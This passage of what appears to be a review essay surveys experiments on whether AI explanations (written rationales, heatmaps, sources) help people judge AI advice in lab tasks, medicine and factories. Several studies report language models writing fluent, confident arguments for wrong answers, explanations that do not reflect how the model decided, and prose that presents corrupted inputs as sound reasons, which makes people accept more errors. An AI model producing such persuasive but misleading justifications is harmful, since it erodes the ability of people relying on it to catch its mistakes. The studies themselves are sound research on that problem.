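| Explanation A | 85% | 70% | 0.51 | 74% | 57.5% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 74% | 65% |
| Explanation C | 85% | 80% | 0.19 | 72% | 52.5% |

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, explanations A and B both raise accuracy by two points. B helps people catch errors, while A makes them more compliant and slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. Explanation C leaves accuracy unchanged, so it would count as zero effect in a meta-analysis, even though it almost destroys people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

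The result also depends on how often the experimenter makes the AI wrong. Explanation A adds two points when the AI is right 80% of the time and subtracts two and a half when it is right 50% of the time. A meta-analysis that averaged the two experiments would show almost no effect, even though people behaved the same way in both.

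## Experiments with written explanations

Most of the explanations in these experiments were weights, rules or lists of features. A language model can instead generate an argument for a verdict in ordinary prose, which might help people check the advice or might only make it sound better.

### A case for either answer

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used 12 factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph defending each answer. Three of the 12 defences of wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one for Brazil, for example, gave the country about 213 million people and the continent about 430 million, which is just under half. The other nine did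 not contradict themselves, and neither did any of the defences of right answers.

A readable formula like the home-equity model doesn't allow this, because its points add up to only one verdict. A written rationale can support either verdict, and its tone gives readers little warning of errors. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, language models state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts.

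A model's stated reasons can also change while its prediction stays the same. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o predict whether a 28-year-old married executive earned more than $108,000 a year. It predicted that she did. They asked it for a plain explanation, which cited factors such as her job, degree and investment gains, and a persuasive one, which added that being Caucasian and born in the United States might give her social and economic advantages. Someone who read only the plain explanation would have had no reason to suspect that race affected the prediction, though even the persuasive one didn't establish that it did.

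In both cases, the prompt told GPT-4o to give its verdict first and explain it afterwards. But Palod and colleagues pointed out that even reasoning a model writes before its answer may not match how it reached that answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, gives the same warning and describes a test in which the researcher changes the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. For example, if a lender's model writes that it refused an applicant because of a low income, it should approve the applicant when the income is raised.

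Even this test can be hard to interpret. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a language model can give different answers and explanations to the same input. Asking for an explanation may also influence the decision. In Marusich and colleagues' materials, three prompts that differed only in the style of explanation they requested produced the same prediction for 56 of 58 people in one dataset and 55 of 58 in another. The few changes may be due to the wording or to chance.

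*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities of explanations. A *faithful* explanation reflects the model's actual computation, a *plausible* one makes sense to people, and a *useful* one helps them achieve their goal. Experiments with users can measure usefulness directly, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

### Plain and persuasive narratives

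Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Martens and colleagues in which people found narratives (explanations written in prose) more convincing than the original explanations about nine times out of ten. Marusich and colleagues recruited 320 people online to test whether narratives also improve decisions. Half predicted whether people in census records had a high income, a task that Alufaisan and colleagues had also used. The other half predicted whether secondary-school students would pass a course.

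Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about three quarters of the time for incomes and two thirds for students. A quarter of the participants saw only the predictions, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extreme narrative. GPT-4o wrote the extreme narratives in a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". In the extreme version, the young executive wields her degree "like a sword of triumph". The text appeared word by word to discourage skimming. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the right answer after each one.

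Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the four displays. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw a neutral narrative than when they saw only the prediction. The persuasive narrative also increased this, but the increase was just short of significant. The extreme narrative had no clear effect, perhaps because people found it unconvincing.

The researchers then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. When people saw predictions alone, they followed the right ones more often than the wrong ones. Narratives raised the rate for wrong predictions at least as much as the rate for right ones, so they seem to have made people slightly worse at telling the two apart. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the result for overall reliance.

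The researchers expected accuracy to fall as the narratives became more persuasive, but it didn't. With 80 people per display, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction, and certainly one as small as the one-point benefit in Haag's meta-analysis. Of the 80 people in each group, 24 did better than the AI with bare predictions and 25 with neutral narratives, compared with 18 and 19 with the two persuasive kinds. This weakly supports the exploratory analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant.

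### More detail about used cars

An experiment with used-car prices shows how a written explanation can improve decisions without helping people notice errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw each car's photographs and specifications, along with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three automotive experts decided the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

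GPT-5.1 had judged every car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the verdict based on both. Some people also saw the two separate verdicts, and some saw a short written explanation for each verdict they saw. The table shows the results for the four groups of 60. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Display | Appropriate reliance | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
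|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict | 61.8% | 68% | 56% | 0.31 |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 64% | 0.24 |
| Combined verdict, explained | 63.9% | 72% | 60% | 0.33 |
| All three verdicts, explained | 66.9% | 77% | 65% | 0.38 |

Appropriate reliance, which here equals the accuracy of the final decisions, rose by about five points from the barest display to the fullest. People with the fullest display followed more of both the right and the wrong advice, and their decisions were more accurate overall because three quarters of the advice was right. The sensitivity measure d′ was low in every group, and the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, well above the best group.

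The explanations on their own look slightly more promising. Averaged over the displays, they raised how often people followed right advice from 70% to 75%, and wrong advice from 60% to 62%. Only the first increase was statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the two effects, so the results don't show that people used the explanations selectively.

When the separate verdicts on a car agreed, showing them increased how often people followed right advice from 71% to 80%, and wrong advice from 62.5% to 75%. Showing them changed almost nothing when they disagreed. People apparently took agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had made the advice equally accurate in both situations. All the verdicts also came from the same model, so two of them could easily share a mistake.

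Mishra and colleagues suggest that neither the separate verdicts nor the explanations gave people any new evidence about the car. An explanation based on the photographs could only describe what participants could already see, which may be why it made the advice more persuasive but no easier to check.

### Well-written explanations of electricity forecasts

Researchers often grade written explanations for qualities such as coherence and clarity, which are much easier to measure than the explanations' effect on decisions. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations from a highly graded method were also useful. A major limitation is that no people took part. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also made all 2,730 judgements in place of human readers.

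An opaque model forecast weekly electricity use in a house near Paris from the use in previous weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays. A language model then turned the SHAP scores for each forecast into prose. In an earlier study, explanations produced this way had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for quality.

In the first task, the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP scores and the model's general accuracy figures, and 39.2% when they also had the written explanation. The other tasks that used ordinary forecasts gave similar results. The judges were slightly better with explanations at predicting how the forecast would respond to changed inputs (57.9% against 53.3%), but the difference was not significant. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

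In one comparison, the judges received placebos, which were explanations of forecasts for a different week. They were right 45.8% of the time with the placebos, 47.9% with the real explanations and 45.0% with no explanation. Their confidence was slightly higher with either kind of text than with none, although the increase for the placebos fell just short of significance. The small difference in accuracy between the placebos and the real explanations suggests that the content of the explanations contributed little.

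The most worrying result came from a test with corrupted inputs. The researchers lowered the past electricity use for cold weeks and raised it for warm weeks, so that the forecasts no longer reflected real use. Then they asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges spotted 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations, but only 15% with them.

These explanations accurately described how the forecasting model had used the corrupted figures. The language model could have detected that the figures made no sense for the season, but it presented them as ordinary reasons. An explanation can therefore accurately describe a forecasting model's calculation and still give false reassurance about the result.

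The judges also approved more of the reliable forecasts when they had explanations (98.3% against 95.0%). If approving a reliable forecast counts as a hit and approving an unreliable one counts as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.1 with or without explanations. The explanations seem to have made the judges more likely to approve any forecast, much as the fuller displays made people more likely to accept any car price. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more susceptible to fluent text than the models were, but that would need to be tested in an experiment with people.

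### Arguments and evidence

The explanations of car prices and incomes mostly argued from facts that participants already had. An explanation can also point to something readers can check, such as a source or a quotation. If Fok and Weld are right that explanations help only when they let people verify the answer, such evidence should help more than argument.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared written explanations with source text in *To Believe or Not To Believe*. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the AI's answer. The third saw a language model's explanation of the answer, without the article.

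Irons and colleagues report how accurate each group was and how many answers it accepted. Given that 30% of the answers were wrong, these two figures are enough to estimate how often each group accepted right answers and how often it accepted wrong ones.

| Display | Time per correct judgement | Accuracy | Accepted right answers (estimate) | Accepted wrong answers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
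| Whole article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Written explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but people who read explanations missed far more of the errors. Compared with the other groups, they also put more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts, but no more in the supporting text. Differences between displays appeared mainly in answers that were lists or summaries. For simple facts such as a location, the display didn't significantly affect accuracy.

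The estimated d′ was between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three groups, so the explanations hardly changed people's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. But people were much more inclined to accept an answer with the explanations than with the paragraphs. The bias measure c was about −0.1 with the paragraphs and −1.2 with the explanations.

Which display is better therefore depends on which kind of mistake does more harm. Suppose an AI extracts 1,000 facts, of which 50 are wrong, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. People with the paragraphs would accept about 10 wrong answers and reject about 150 right ones. People with explanations would accept about 30 wrong answers and reject about 18 right ones. A medical researcher who can easily recheck rejected answers would prefer the paragraphs, because nobody will recheck a wrong answer that has been accepted.

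This was a somewhat unfair test of the explanations. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, so participants had good reason to rely on what it wrote. In fact, the researchers had told the language model to justify every answer, although for some wrong answers it explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants would have had more reason to be suspicious if they had known about this instruction.

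Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated evidence from argument more finely in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with help from an AI that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of this output. The main comparisons covered the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60% of the time.

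People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did best when the verdict was right (about 86%), but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong.

This supports the distinction between evidence and argument, but it doesn't show that argument alone misleads people. The harm was not statistically significant when people saw only the reasoning or only the verdict. People were clearly misled only when the verdict came with reasoning or a confidence figure, so the problem may be the combination.

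For each sentence, one group saw an argument that it was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This group did no better or worse than unaided people, whichever verdict the AI had reached. Showing both sides removed the over-reliance on the AI, but also the benefit of its help. The researchers think people may have ignored both arguments.

In a later round with the same pool of people, evidence no longer helped with the hardest sentences, and the full output, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate than they were alone. The group had become more practised, and its unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Practised checkers may be able to find the evidence themselves, in which case only the misleading part of the assistance would affect them.

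Kim and colleagues' experiment with 308 people also provides evidence for sources over explanations alone. Each participant answered eight of the factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. When the AI was right and gave no sources, adding an explanation increased agreement from 67% to 78%. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, explanations also increased agreement with wrong answers. Sources reduced over-reliance. Contradictions in some of the explanations also reduced it, which suggests that people notice some flaws in an argument.

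A preliminary study, in which participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT, shows how sources can help. Participants gave a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked its sources. But in four of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still gave ChatGPT's wrong answer.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source only 22–28% of the time. So in their own experiment, they put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the AI's verdict on each claim, which was wrong half the time, along with its degree of certainty, and could open two documents with a click. They then chose whether to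 use the verdict or do more research.

This time, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. The researchers also varied the explanation. Some participants read why the AI had reached its verdict, some read why it was certain or uncertain, and the rest read only a restatement of the verdict and certainty.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
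| Of the AI's uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None | 73% | 36% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts. d′ comes to about 1.0 in every group, so participants were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and explanations neither helped nor harmed them. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the evidence at hand prevented the over-reliance seen in other studies. That is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it because every participant had the evidence.

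Explanations did lead people to read less of the evidence. Participants opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55–57% of the time with one. This did no measurable harm here, where the documents were short. But some participants evidently used the explanation as a substitute for the evidence, which would be riskier if the explanation misrepresented it.

In the experiment, one explanation of the AI's uncertainty quoted a headline misleadingly. The headline denied that a professor had said a windmill would never repay the energy invested in it, but the explanation quoted part of it without the denial and presented that part as support for the claim. Readers who took the quotation as proof would have been misled, though they could have seen the mistake at once by opening the article.

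## Experiments with professionals

Most participants in the experiments so far were new to the task. A professional can check a system's reasons against years of experience, so white-box assistance might help professionals notice errors that other people miss. Experiments in sleep medicine and in a factory both report large benefits, but the factory result is much more convincing.

### Scoring sleep recordings

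Arousals are brief disruptions of sleep, and doctors count them to diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. Trained scorers find them by reviewing an overnight recording of a patient's brain activity, breathing, pulse and movements. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance with eight professional scorers, each with at least four years' experience in sleep diagnostics.

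The AI shaded the parts of a recording where an arousal had probably begun. With black-box assistance, scorers saw only these suggestions. The white-box version added feature attributions, which marked the influential moments in the ten most important signals, and a chart of the signals that mattered most overall. It also showed the model's confidence at each moment and the threshold above which the model made a suggestion.

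The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of confidence figures. The scorers rated the two about equally helpful, giving the moment-by-moment confidence display 8.5 out of 10 and the attributions for individual arousals 8.4.

Each scorer worked with both kinds of assistance in two ways. Sometimes the suggestions were there from the start, and sometimes scorers marked a recording alone and then went through it again with the AI as a check. To save time, they scored each recording only up to 1 a.m., which covered about three hours of the sleeper's night.

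Kraft and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. *Precision* is the share of a scorer's marks that are right, and *recall* is the share of real arousals that the scorer marks. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either one is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the two recordings in the later checks, the AI made 130 correct suggestions and 80 wrong ones, and it missed 30 arousals. Its precision was 0.62 (130/210), its recall was 0.81 (130/160), and its F1 was 0.70.

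The researchers then divided each team's F1 (a team being a scorer with the AI) by the F1 of the AI alone.

| Assistance | Team's F1 | AI's own F1 | Team's F1 ÷ AI's F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, as a later check | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 66 minutes |
| Black-box, as a later check | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 38 minutes |
| White-box, from the start | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 36 minutes |
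| Black-box, from the start | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 18 minutes |

When people received assistance as a later check, white-box assistance gave a relative score about 30% higher than black-box assistance, a statistically significant difference. When they had assistance from the start, the difference was about 8% and not significant. Kraft and colleagues conclude that transparency is the key to better results.

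### One recording for each condition

The experiment can't support that conclusion, because all eight scorers did the white-box check on one patient's recording and the black-box check on another's. Anything unusual about either patient would look like an effect of transparency.

The significance test shows that the scorers consistently came closer to the AI's score on one recording than on the other, but the recordings themselves could have caused that difference. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions but always paired each recording with the same display. If half the scorers had seen the recordings with the displays swapped, the experiment could have separated the effect of the display from the effect of the recording.

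The researchers tried to choose recordings on which the AI performed similarly. Over the whole night, its F1 was 0.73 on the recording for the white-box check and 0.72 on the one for the black-box check. But the scorers stopped at 1 a.m., and up to that point the AI's F1 scores were 0.66 and 0.75, respectively.

About half of the white-box teams' 30% advantage comes from dividing each team's F1 by its AI's score, which was lower for the white-box teams. Their own F1 was only 13% higher. When scorers had the AI from the start, the black-box teams had the higher F1 (0.58 against 0.54), and the white-box teams were ahead only after the division.

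A fairer comparison is how much each scorer improved on their own unaided marks for the same recording. Kraft and colleagues report this for the total number of arousals, which matters more for diagnosis than the exact position of each one. Their measure of how close scorers' totals came to the hospital's rose from 0.72 to 0.82 with white-box assistance and from 0.73 to 0.78 with black-box assistance. This also favours the white-box display, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

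### Right by one standard, wrong by another

The benchmark also favoured people who followed the AI. One hospital expert's marks from routine work served as the benchmark for each recording, and the researchers had trained the AI on marks from the same hospital. Someone who accepted every suggestion and added nothing would have had a relative score of 1.0, higher than the average in any of the four conditions.

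A scorer who recognised the AI's errors and accepted only its 130 correct suggestions would have done better still, with an F1 of 0.90, or 1.28 times the AI's own score. Kraft and colleagues warn that a high relative score may reflect trust or compliance instead of improvement.

They also built a second benchmark, a consensus of the marks that the eight scorers and the hospital's expert had made without AI. A statistical method gave more weight to people whose marks seemed more reliable. The next table compares the two benchmarks, using the later checks with both kinds of assistance.

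| Benchmark | Scorers alone | Scorers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital expert's marks | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Consensus | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

After checking their work with the AI, scorers had on average about 47 more marks than before. About 30 of these were right by the hospital's standard, but only about 13 were right by the consensus. The AI had moved the scorers towards the hospital's way of marking, which a laboratory might want for consistency, but this is different from helping them recognise the AI's mistakes.

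Using the consensus as the standard, Kraft and colleagues conclude that scorers could not reliably tell the AI's right suggestions from its wrong ones, but their counts suggest a slight ability to do so. If nearly all the new marks came from the AI, scorers adopted about half of the right suggestions they hadn't already marked, and between a quarter and two fifths of the wrong ones. Most of the new suggestions were wrong by the consensus standard, however, so scorers still added more errors than correct marks.

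The consensus is also a flawed benchmark, because it was based partly on the scorers' unaided marks and so favors their unaided work. The scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance (an average kappa of 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Because they agreed so little about what counts as an arousal, neither benchmark gives strong evidence about whether the AI made them more accurate.

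The scorers added more marks after the white-box check than after the black-box one, and they rarely deleted any after either check. The recordings may also explain this difference. But the difference is consistent with the experiments with lay people, in which explanations often made people follow advice more without helping them judge it.

### What the scorers preferred

The scorers preferred white-box assistance. They rated its usefulness 9.0 out of 10 and their trust in it 8.8, compared with 7.4 and 7.3 for the black-box version. They also trusted white-box assistance slightly more than their own unaided scoring, which they rated 8.4. Seven of the eight would use the system as it was or with minor changes.

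One scorer greatly overestimated the AI's accuracy, saying that it had marked 95% of arousals correctly. On the recordings in the later checks, 62% of its suggestions were right by the hospital's standard and 35% by the consensus. In another session, with black-box assistance from the start, this scorer looked only at the suggested arousals, accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes. This produced the most accurate total of any team because the AI did well on that recording, but it would have failed on one where the AI missed many arousals.

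The scorers did learn something about the model from the explanations. The overall chart showed that the model gave the most weight to breathing movements and pulse, although professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain signals. One scorer noticed that the AI used very different data than a human scorer would, and another proposed giving more weight to the brain signals. These are useful criticisms of the model, but they don't show which of its individual suggestions were wrong.

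The chart may not describe the model accurately. The attribution method needs a neutral input to compare each recording with, and Kraft and colleagues used random noise, which they acknowledge may distort the results for some signals. They thought any unfaithful explanations would let them see whether scorers noticed. All eight scorers described the explanations as completely understandable.

White-box assistance took about twice as long as black-box assistance, partly because the researchers required scorers to engage with the explanations. Scorers got faster with practice, so white-box assistance might take less time in daily use. Their impressions of speed were unreliable. One said that scoring "went much faster" with white-box assistance. This was true when the AI was available from the start, but the same scorer's white-box check took about twice as long as the black-box check.

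### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports one experiment with factory workers and another with radiologists. Within each experiment, the researchers showed everyone the same images and assigned people to displays at random, which avoided the main problem of the sleep study.

At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defect such as a missing or wrongly fitted component. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100, and workers knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half the workers saw only the score, while the others also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the board differed from faultless ones. Everyone had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

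In the second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. They scored about the same with or without a heatmap of the regions that had most influenced the AI.

In the table of results, *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of faulty cases that people identified and the share of sound cases that they identified. The d′ values are calculated from the average rates of following right and wrong advice.

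| Group | Balanced accuracy | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, score only | 88.6% | 93.5% | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| Factory workers, with heatmap | 96.3% | 98.6% | 3.1% | 4.1 |
| Radiologists, score only | 79.1% | 72.4% | 42.3% | 0.8 |
| Radiologists, with heatmap | 83.8% | 82.1% | 49.2% | 0.9 |

With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice, and nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI alone. They didn't take any longer, at about five seconds per board.

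Most of the heatmaps' benefit came from workers overruling correct advice less often. The AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards. Workers who saw only the score corrected about 4.3 of those errors on average, but wrongly overruled the AI on nearly 13 boards. Those with heatmaps corrected 4.8 errors and wrongly overruled the AI on fewer than three boards. In the review rule, the heatmap slightly raised *r*, the chance of correcting an error, and greatly lowered *f*, the chance of overruling a correct verdict.

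The heatmap probably worked so well because workers could check it against the board. When it coloured a component, they could compare that component with the one in the reference picture and see whether it was missing, reversed or normal, so a false alarm would be obvious. Fok and Weld expect this kind of explanation to help because it makes the answer easier to verify. An arrow pointing at the suspicious component might have worked just as well, even though it would reveal nothing else about the model.

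A repeat of the factory experiment with online workers who had no experience inspecting circuit boards supports this interpretation. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the professionals. Comparing a highlighted component with a reference picture evidently required little expertise.

The radiologists were also more accurate with heatmaps, because they accepted more of the AI's correct advice and so raised fewer false alarms. But they followed wrong advice slightly more often. With or without heatmaps, they found 90.4% of the X-rays that had lesions.

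Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations made professionals more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only in the factory. Radiologists who saw heatmaps were slightly less likely to do so. The AI was wrong about only five X-rays, so this is not good evidence that the heatmaps did harm, but there is also no sign that they helped radiologists spot errors.

A heatmap of an X-ray is harder to check than one of a circuit board. It shows a radiologist where a shadow is, but the radiologist must still make the difficult judgement of whether that shadow is a lesion. The radiologists had no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. The heatmap may still have reassured them about the rest of the image, which would explain why they raised fewer false alarms.

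Faults were more common in both experiments than they are in professional work. Fourteen percent of the images contained one, while lung nodules appear in roughly one chest X-ray in 500. People who expect almost every image to be normal may pay less attention to the heatmap, or to the image itself.

### Smaller benefits in other medical experiments

Another experiment suggests that most of the benefit of AI assistance in medical imaging comes from the AI's prediction. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The reviewers rated the experiment as having a low risk of bias, a rating they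 gave to only eight studies, about a sixth of those they examined.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues deliberately showed participants explained advice from a systematically biased model as well as from a normal one. According to Senoner and colleagues, explanations in that study improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over black-box advice, about a third of the gain among the radiologists in their own study. They suggest that the biased model may have reduced participants' trust in the AI and so made the benefit smaller.

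A 1.5-point gain in accuracy could come entirely from clinicians following the sound advice more often, so it is not evidence that explanations protected them from the biased model.

The form of the explanation may also matter. Kraft and colleagues describe an experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) in which physicians read chest X-rays with AI assistance. The physicians were more accurate, and more receptive to the AI, when it highlighted features of the patient's own image than when it gave a more general explanation based on typical examples. They were mostly unaware of this influence, so asking them which explanation helped would not have revealed it.

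### Novices and experts

In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023; also summarised by Kraft and colleagues), explanations of AI advice helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. As Senoner and colleagues point out, the explanations were annotations by human experts, so they may have been better than those a real system would have produced.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) brings together four studies of medical AI. It reports 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the samples it lists add up to 314 people. Most of the data come from a study of endoscopy videos in which all 274 participants had the same kind of assistance. Only two studies compared advice with and without explanations, one with 12 radiologists reading knee scans and the other with 21 doctors reading ECGs.

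The ECG study used the same design as the study described earlier, mixing sound and faulty explanations. After seeing advice without an explanation, novices changed their diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, always to match the AI, while experts changed theirs in fewer than a tenth. By Campagner and colleagues' measures, advice influenced novices more appropriately when it came without an explanation.

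Novices could have benefited without being good at spotting errors, because the AI was right 70% of the time and the doctors as a whole were right only 56% of the time on their own.

The comparison with explained advice is also biased against the explanations. Doctors always saw the advice alone first and could change their diagnosis before the explanation appeared. Doctors who had already accepted the AI's answer had no reason to switch again, so the explanation had less chance to influence them.

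In the knee study, when specialists ended up agreeing with the AI, they were wrong 15% of the time if it showed a heatmap and 7% of the time if it didn't. Among sub-specialists, the figures were 10% and 7%. This might mean that heatmaps made wrong advice more convincing and that extra expertise gave some protection. But only 60 of the 120 scans had heatmaps, and those scans may have been harder.

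Specialists changed only 6% to 8% of their answers, and sub-specialists about 4%. The AI had no statistically significant overall effect on their accuracy, with or without heatmaps.

Campagner and colleagues also recommend different assistance for different groups, such as AI advice with explanations for junior doctors reading spinal X-rays, but possibly no AI for senior doctors. The X-ray study had only seven orthopaedists across three levels of seniority, too few to support such specific advice. All seven saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, so the study can't show that the explanations were what helped the junior doctors.

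The endoscopy study gives much better evidence about expertise, though not about explanations. Both specialists and trainees made significantly fewer errors when an AI marked suspicious areas with arrows and circles. At least in this task, experienced doctors could benefit from an AI that pointed to the right place.

### Advice before or after a person's own judgement

In all four of Campagner and colleagues' studies, doctors gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers could therefore distinguish two mistakes: keeping a wrong answer after right advice, and giving up a right answer after wrong advice. They measure each mistake with an odds ratio that compares it with the corresponding good decision. A value above 1 means the mistake was more common.

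| Task | Doctors | Changed their answer | Keeping a wrong answer | Giving up a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 12 | 6% | 6.94 | 0.02 |
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 8% | 1.90 | 0.21 |
| ECGs | 21 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 24% | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Doctors who started with the right answer usually kept it when the AI was wrong. In the two studies where doctors most often kept a wrong answer, they were more likely to reject right advice than to use it to correct themselves. The knee specialists barely used the AI. For these doctors, under-reliance was a bigger problem than over-reliance, so an explanation could have improved their accuracy just by making them more willing to accept advice.

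Campagner and colleagues also calculate that reliance was appropriate in only about half of all cases, and in 28% of cases for the knee scans. These figures are harder to interpret because, when a doctor and the AI were both right from the start, the measure counted reliance as appropriate only if the doctor became more confident. A doctor who was already completely confident could not do so.

Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may have made the doctors stubborn. It protects a right answer from bad advice, but may also make a wrong one harder to give up. None of the four studies included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much the order contributed to the doctors' resistance. Senoner and colleagues' radiologists saw the advice together with the image and, without heatmaps, followed 42% of the wrong predictions. But some of the radiologists would have made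 the same mistakes without advice, so this isn't a fair comparison with the four studies.

Kraft and colleagues varied whether scorers had the AI from the start or used it as a later check. The scorers' total arousal counts were closer to the hospital's when they used it as a later check. Teams that had the AI from the start undercounted by about 24 percentage points more on average. For example, white-box teams that used it as a later check undercounted by 14%, while black-box teams that had it from the start undercounted by 43%. The timing of the advice had a significant effect on these totals, and transparency did not.

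This result could also come from differences between the recordings, since each timing used its own pair. It also has a mechanical explanation, because most scorers began with too few marks and the later check mainly led them to add more. This brought their totals closer to the hospital's whether or not each new mark was in the right place. The scorer who trusted the AI most already tended to mark too many arousals, so adding more moved that person's total further from the hospital's.

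Six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start, and it roughly halved the time they needed. One warned that this was easier for experienced scorers but "somewhat tempting for newcomers". A newcomer who reviews only the AI's suggestions gets little practice at finding the arousals it misses. Scoring the recording before seeing the suggestions avoids this, and some designs go further and make people think before they can accept advice.

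A hospital can also have physicians review the cases the AI is uncertain about, as in the best of the designs that Agarwal and colleagues tested. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) evaluated this approach on chest X-rays from patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. The AI was more accurate on the easier X-rays, and physicians on the difficult ones. Having the AI read every X-ray first and pass the uncertain ones to physicians gave better results than either did alone.

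The physicians' own uncertainty was also informative, because the AI was often more accurate on the X-rays they were unsure about. But the AI was generally better at flagging its own possible errors, and it flagged more uncertain cases.

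## Studies in working organisations

The results of short experiments may not carry over to a real office or hospital, where people have deadlines, colleagues and knowledge that no experimenter gave them. Two teams have compared transparent and opaque assistance in field experiments, which use an organisation's own tasks. Written rationales made people follow an AI more in one experiment, but in the other people followed a readable formula less than an opaque model.

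### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs yearly competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. Its staff screen every application and reject about half before outside judges see the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an early draft of a study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment on this first screening. The researchers randomly picked 48 of the 531 proposals in Solve's 2024 health competition and recruited 228 people to screen them.

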